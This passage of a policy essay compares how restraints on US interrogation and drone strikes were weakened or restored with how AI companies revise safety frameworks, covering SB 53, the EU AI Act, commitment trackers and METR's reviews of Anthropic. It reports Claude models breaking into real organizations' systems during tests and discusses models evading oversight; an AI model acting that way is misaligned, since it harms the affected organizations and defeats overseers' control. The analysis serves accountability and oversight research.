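The second company's agent may be as safe as the first's, or even safer. But the first company's agent could have failed its test, whereas a company that wants to drop a safeguard can cite a clean record at any time before its first accident. The second company's record also comes from a period when people were still approving deletions, so it reflects the agent and the reviewers together and can't show how the agent will behave alone.

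The difference between the companies suggests four tests for a real change. The people making it should have said what evidence would justify it before they had that evidence. They should have announced it clearly enough for those affected to know which rule had changed and in which direction. Someone who gains nothing from the change should have checked the evidence. The change should also be reversible, with a stated result that would lead to restoring the safeguard and enough trained people to restore it. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for releasing AI models in stages. They want each stage to require positive evidence of safety, with enforceable criteria for going back and with different people holding the power to halt and the power to ship.

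A company could pass all four tests with a standard so low that any agent would meet it, so someone still has to judge the standard. A justified change can also fail the first test, because people who write a rule for a new technology may not know what evidence will matter. The torture memoranda fail all four tests. There was no prior standard, the change was kept secret, nobody independent checked the medical claims, and the opinions specified no finding that would end the program.

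Anthropic's August 2026 decision to make automated approval the default in its coding agent does better, because the company announced the change and published experimental results. But Anthropic ran the experiment itself. The tool does return to manual approval after repeated blocks, but only for the current session, so this isn't a condition for reversing the default.

The same company's withdrawal of its promise to pause is a harder case. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the original idea, explains that the policy was partly meant to create "forcing functions" that would make developers hurry to build safeguards. The essay also describes what worked and what didn't.

 

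GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice, though GovAI worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Anthropic with extensive public reasoning, and contrasts this with revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind that weakened commitments or made them less specific without clear justification.

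A company can explain its main decision candidly and still leave readers unaware of smaller ones, as Anthropic did when it announced this revision of its policy. By Zhu's count, the revision made 86 material changes, and Anthropic's account omitted 27 of them and described another 31 only vaguely. One omitted change removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most revisions of the policy, but Zhu found none for this one, the largest.

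### What trackers of AI commitments measure

Zhu's study comes closest to measuring whether companies announce their changes. It covers the safety frameworks of twelve developers and traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Companies published accounts of eight revisions, and readers would not have learned this for 252 of the 392 material changes in them (64 percent). In 134 of those cases, the account at least mentioned the commitment or its general type. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

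Companies made 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, so a framework can grow while many of its older promises weaken. Companies failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It replaced that definition with acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

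Zhu wrote the codebook and made the final decisions, and only language models checked them, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The study also doesn't show why commitments weakened. Barkett and colleagues expect drifting companies to adopt more permissive language and entrench their exceptions for competition, while those that are learning would qualify or strengthen their thresholds. Zhu's results look more like drift, but someone would still have to compare the timing of the revisions with rivals' moves.

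Other trackers record changes as they happen. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* has checked the terms of generative AI services twice a day since November 2025 and now covers 56 documents from 12 services. These tools can detect an added "unless" or a deleted word within hours, but a person still has to judge whether the change matters.

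The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) provides that kind of judgment by having reviewers grade companies. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of these companies cited competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked first with a C+. An overall grade combines many indicators, so improvement in one area could hide a serious retreat in another.

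All of these track what companies write or what reviewers think of it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how models behave. Its system repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues and records when they refuse to answer, and it detected unannounced changes in company policy. Refusing to answer is very different from seeking human approval, but an outsider could use the same method to check whether an agent still stops to ask before a risky step.

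Oversight inside a company is harder to observe. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal a loss of control over AI, warns that a person can be present in a process without really overseeing it. Approval times would be a good indicator of real oversight, but usually only the organization has them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes fourteen metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research, some of which track AI's role in important decisions. It suggests surveying staff about how much oversight people exercise when AI is involved in high-stakes decisions. Such a survey could also cover whether anyone had objected and what happened next.

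## What keeps a restraint in force or restores it

American policy after 2001 offers a rough natural experiment in how to strengthen a weakening restraint. Congress and the Supreme Court gradually put limits on interrogation into law, while presidents kept the limits on drone strikes in documents that any successor could replace with a signature.

### Interrogation moves into statute

In September 2005 an Army captain, Ian Fishback, wrote to Senator John McCain that he had spent more than a year asking his superiors what standards governed the treatment of prisoners, without getting a clear answer. McCain, whom North Vietnamese interrogators had tortured, was sponsoring an amendment that became part of the Detainee Treatment Act. The Senate approved the amendment 90 to 9 despite a veto threat, and President Bush signed the act in December.

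The act forbade cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere in the world. Officials therefore gained much less by classifying a method as cruel treatment rather than torture, as the 2002 memorandum had done. The act also limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual, a public document, but left the CIA free to use others. Schmidt and Sikkink write that the administration also demanded and got immunity for past torture in the act. When Bush signed it, he declared that he would interpret the ban consistently with his powers as commander in chief.

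In June 2006 the Supreme Court decided *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, a challenge to the military trial of Osama bin Laden's former driver. Five justices held that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. Violating Common Article 3 was then a federal war crime, so the ruling exposed CIA officers to prosecution for cruelty short of torture, even though the case did not concern interrogation. In September Bush acknowledged the secret prisons and moved 14 prisoners from them to Guantánamo.

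The restraint then loosened again. In October Congress retroactively narrowed the war crimes law. In July 2007 a presidential order and a new legal opinion by Steven Bradbury allowed the CIA to resume several techniques, but not waterboarding, which the agency had last used in 2003.

On January 22, 2009, President Obama ordered every agency to follow the Army Field Manual, closed the CIA's prisons and told officials not to rely on the Bush administration's legal opinions about interrogation. *How Norms Die* says this arguably revived the norm against torture. But a later president could undo Obama's executive order with another one. Congress wrote the order's central limit into law in November 2015, after the Senate had approved the provision by 78 votes to 21. The law bars every agency except federal law enforcement agencies, such as the FBI, from using an interrogation technique that the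 manual does not authorize. The manual must stay public, the Pentagon must review it every three years, and any revision must be published 30 days before it takes effect.

The earlier statute banned torture but left officials to argue about what counted as torture. The 2015 law limits interrogators to the methods listed in a manual, so a lawyer who wants to allow a method has to find it there or get the manual changed in public.

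### Why waterboarding did not return

Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on a promise to "bring back a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding". Days after he took office, a draft order leaked. It would have revoked Obama's order and had officials consider whether to revive the CIA's program and change the manual. In 2019, Schmidt and Sikkink found that the administration had put no torture policy into effect, and described resistance from human rights advocates, members of Congress and important parts of the national security establishment.

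The statute probably helped prevent a return to torture. The drafters' interest in changing the interrogation manual suggests that they knew they could not ignore it, and McCain responded to the leaked draft by saying that "the law is the law". But Trump's own appointees also opposed bringing torture back. His defense secretary, James Mattis, thought it worked badly, and Trump said he would defer to him. Mike Pompeo, his first CIA director, told senators that he would refuse an order to resume the CIA's old interrogation techniques. The government also had fewer occasions for torture than in 2002, because local allies held most captured members of the Islamic State. Nobody knows whether the law would have prevented torture if a determined president had had a willing CIA director and a prisoner who seemed to know about the next attack.

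Ten years after Trump promised to bring back waterboarding, the 2015 law that bars it has not been repealed, and the CIA is not known to have resumed it. Outsiders can't be certain, since the government took four years to admit that the first program existed. The law also covers only prisoners whom the United States holds or effectively controls. In March 2025 the government sent more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, where many later said that guards had beaten them.

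### Strikes under presidential rules

Presidents have changed the rules for killing terrorism suspects outside recognized war zones six times since 2013, and none of the changes needed a vote in Congress.

| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Obama | Targets must pose a "continuing, imminent threat"; near certainty that no civilian will be hurt |
| 2016 | Obama | The government must publish yearly figures for strikes and deaths |
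| 2017 | Trump | Targets need not pose an imminent threat; officials below the White House decide on individual strikes |
| 2019 | Trump | The duty to publish yearly figures ends |
| 2022 | Biden | The president must generally approve each person added to the target list |
| 2025 | Trump | Commanders regain wide authority to choose targets |

A president could also exempt a particular place from the rules. In 2016 Obama exempted the area around the Libyan city of Sirte by classing it as an area of active hostilities. Trump did the same for parts of Yemen and Somalia in early 2017, months before he replaced the rules.

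The rules had some effect while they lasted. Trump's 2017 version kept near certainty that no civilians would be harmed as its default standard, even though he disliked the rest of Obama's policy. It is harder to tell whether the rules reduced the number of strikes. By the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, strikes in Pakistan fell from 50 in 2012 to 3 in 2016, but they had been falling since 2010.

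Reporting on civilian casualties allows a closer comparison, because both a presidential order and a statute required it. Obama's 2016 order applied to every agency. In 2017 Congress required the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed in its operations. Trump's administration missed the order's 2018 deadline and revoked the order's reporting requirement in 2019, saying such legislation made it superfluous. The Pentagon still had to report under the statute, but no equivalent law covered the CIA.

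### How strong the evidence is

The contrast between interrogation and drone strikes is only moderate evidence for putting a restraint in a statute. Strikes were more popular than torture and seemed more useful, so presidents had more reason to loosen the rules on them. Obama's order on interrogation also outlasted his presidency, although by then the 2015 law had made revoking it much less useful. The United States already had a criminal statute against torture in 2002. The Church Committee's failed bill might have made the assassination ban harder to change, but government lawyers would still have interpreted it.

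The evidence is better for having someone other than the bound party interpret the rule. *Hamdan* and the 1999 Israeli judgment each changed an unwilling government's conduct within months. Neither ruling settled the matter, because Congress soon narrowed the American war crimes law and Israeli interrogators kept the defense of necessity. There is less evidence that precise definitions help. The Field Manual forbids waterboarding by name, which leaves little room for argument, but no president has yet tried hard to get around the manual.

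When a legal interpretation becomes public, critics can challenge it, but they may not succeed. The Justice Department withdrew the 2002 torture memorandum within weeks after it leaked. The Army published Hays Parks's memorandum on assassination in 1989, and officials still rely on its reasoning.

Expiry dates on exceptions have the worst record of keeping a restraint in force. Israeli ministers kept renewing their temporary permission for harsher interrogation. The War Powers Resolution generally gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorized. In 2011 Harold Koh argued that bombing Libya was not "hostilities", and in 2025 the Trump administration argued the same about destroying boats whose crews could not shoot back. An expiry date can force a new decision, but it achieves little if the people using the exception also decide whether it has ended.

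Professional dissent has worked when the dissenter could reach someone with power over the policy. In January 2003 Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, threatened to put his objections to harsh methods at Guantánamo in a signed memorandum, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld suspended the methods. Three months later, after a review that relied on John Yoo's reasoning, Rumsfeld approved a different list of methods. Fishback's letter helped McCain's case in the Senate, but the FBI agents who withdrew from the CIA's interrogations did not stop them. *How Norms Die* suggests designing institutions so that policymakers cannot easily sideline professionals who object, and compares this with protecting central banks from political pressure.

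Published figures and objections from other governments have less effect on the government that broke the rule. The official 2016 figures on drone strikes caused little controversy, and foreign protests did not end the CIA's program. Objections may have more effect on other states. Schmidt and Sikkink report that Qatar withdrew its reservations to the torture convention, perhaps because other countries had objected.

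### Laws for AI companies

Three laws turn some of the AI companies' promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. Each of the eight counter-mechanisms exists in some form for AI, although several of the AI versions are weak.

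| Counter-mechanism | Current AI version | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | SB 53's duty to follow a published framework | Compliance with the company's own text | Any particular safeguard in that text |
| Precise definition | SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations | Coverage without a dispute about a model's abilities | Care with models trained on less |
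| Outside interpreter | The EU's AI Office | Documents, access for testing, and limits on a model's sale in Europe | Anything about military use |
| Published interpretation | SB 53's 30-day notice of changes | A public reason for each material change | A good reason |
| Expiring exception | A yearly review of SB 53's definitions from 2027 | Advice to the legislature | An end to any exception |
| Protected dissent | A California whistleblower's right to sue | A court hearing about retaliation | An answer to the original objection |
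| Public count | California's yearly incident summary from 2027 | Combined, anonymous figures | The names of the companies |
| Peer objection | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge by AI companies | Nothing, though signatories can cite it against each other | Continued membership |

California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to companies that develop the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

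The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company manages the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The law requires a company to follow its own framework but usually allows it to weaken that framework openly.

Legislators had considered a stronger bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, according to another analysis, published by the California Legislature. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company above the revenue threshold.

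New York's law is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. The EU's law goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of their own policies. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the EU's law nor California's could have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the EU excludes military uses and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the "lawful activity of the federal government", according to AGORA's text of the law.

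California's incident reporting rule also covers less than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. A developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people face imminent danger. Most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can count without such harm if it materially raises catastrophic risk.

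Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions and reported no injuries, so SB 53 probably did not require it to report the cases. The public learned of them because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

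### What outside reviewers can do

An outside reviewer can check a company's reasoning even without power over its decisions. In May 2026 the research nonprofit METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the report. It found the report's own evidence inadequate, criticized the reliance on a small staff survey and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

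In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a later version of the company's case that October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither. But they worked only from the company's internal report, so they could judge its argument more easily than they could discover anything it had left out.

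By then the terms for future work had changed. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without risk of a veto. Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

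Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside interpreter's role is to raise such disagreements, though Anthropic's own officers still decide.

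The public could not check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose this and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. That is better than undisclosed redactions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the main question.

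Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, shares a building with employees of AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The point about authority is correct, but the charge of dependence is harder to sustain after METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had missed its own threshold.

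Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that auditors normally check claims against an agreed standard. AI companies do not yet make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of their systems, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Even an independent auditor with full legal powers would still need to know what result counted as a failure.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer reaches any conclusion, because preparing for it can uncover problems that an internal search missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This single case can't show how often preparing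 for review uncovers such problems.

### The case against formal rules

Formal rules can go out of date, especially in a field as fast-changing as AI. A threshold based on computing power becomes a poor measure of danger if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less of it. Legislators can reduce this problem by specifying who may change a rule, and how openly, while leaving its details adjustable. The interrogation law does this with its public manual, and California will review the definitions in its AI law, SB 53, every year. But SB 53 leaves nearly all the content of the rules to the companies, so it will not go out of date quickly but may do little to stop a company that wants weaker rules.

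A company that holds back may also leave the work to a less careful rival, as the FBI did when it left the CIA's prisoners to other interrogators. This is a good reason to prefer rules that bind every large developer, though a California or EU law may not apply to developers elsewhere. Dario Amodei argues, in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a company can raise the industry's standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier. He may be right, but the same belief gives the company a continuing reason not to fall behind.

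Requiring officials to state their policy can legitimize it, as Charli Carpenter warned about targeted killing. Obama's 2013 rules probably made drone strikes easier to defend, because officials could point to a careful procedure. SB 53 carries a similar risk, since each company must publish its reasons for weakening its framework and rivals can reuse them. But the public could not object to the secret torture memoranda until one leaked. Disclosure seems most useful before a practice becomes familiar, while people can still reject the policy.

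Lawyers can also exploit the wording of written rules. An appendix to the Army Field Manual, for example, permits interrogators to isolate some prisoners and limit them to four hours of continuous sleep a day. Vague rules don't prevent this, since lawyers narrowed Ford's assassination ban even though it didn't define assassination. But a law that makes companies keep their own promises gives them a particular reason to promise less.

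Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of doing roughly that. By Mowshowitz's account, Calvin said Anthropic was the first company to write a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its main safety policy, and that the framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and had argued for a stronger version. If SB 53 applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic could abandon a promise found only in its main policy without breaking the law.
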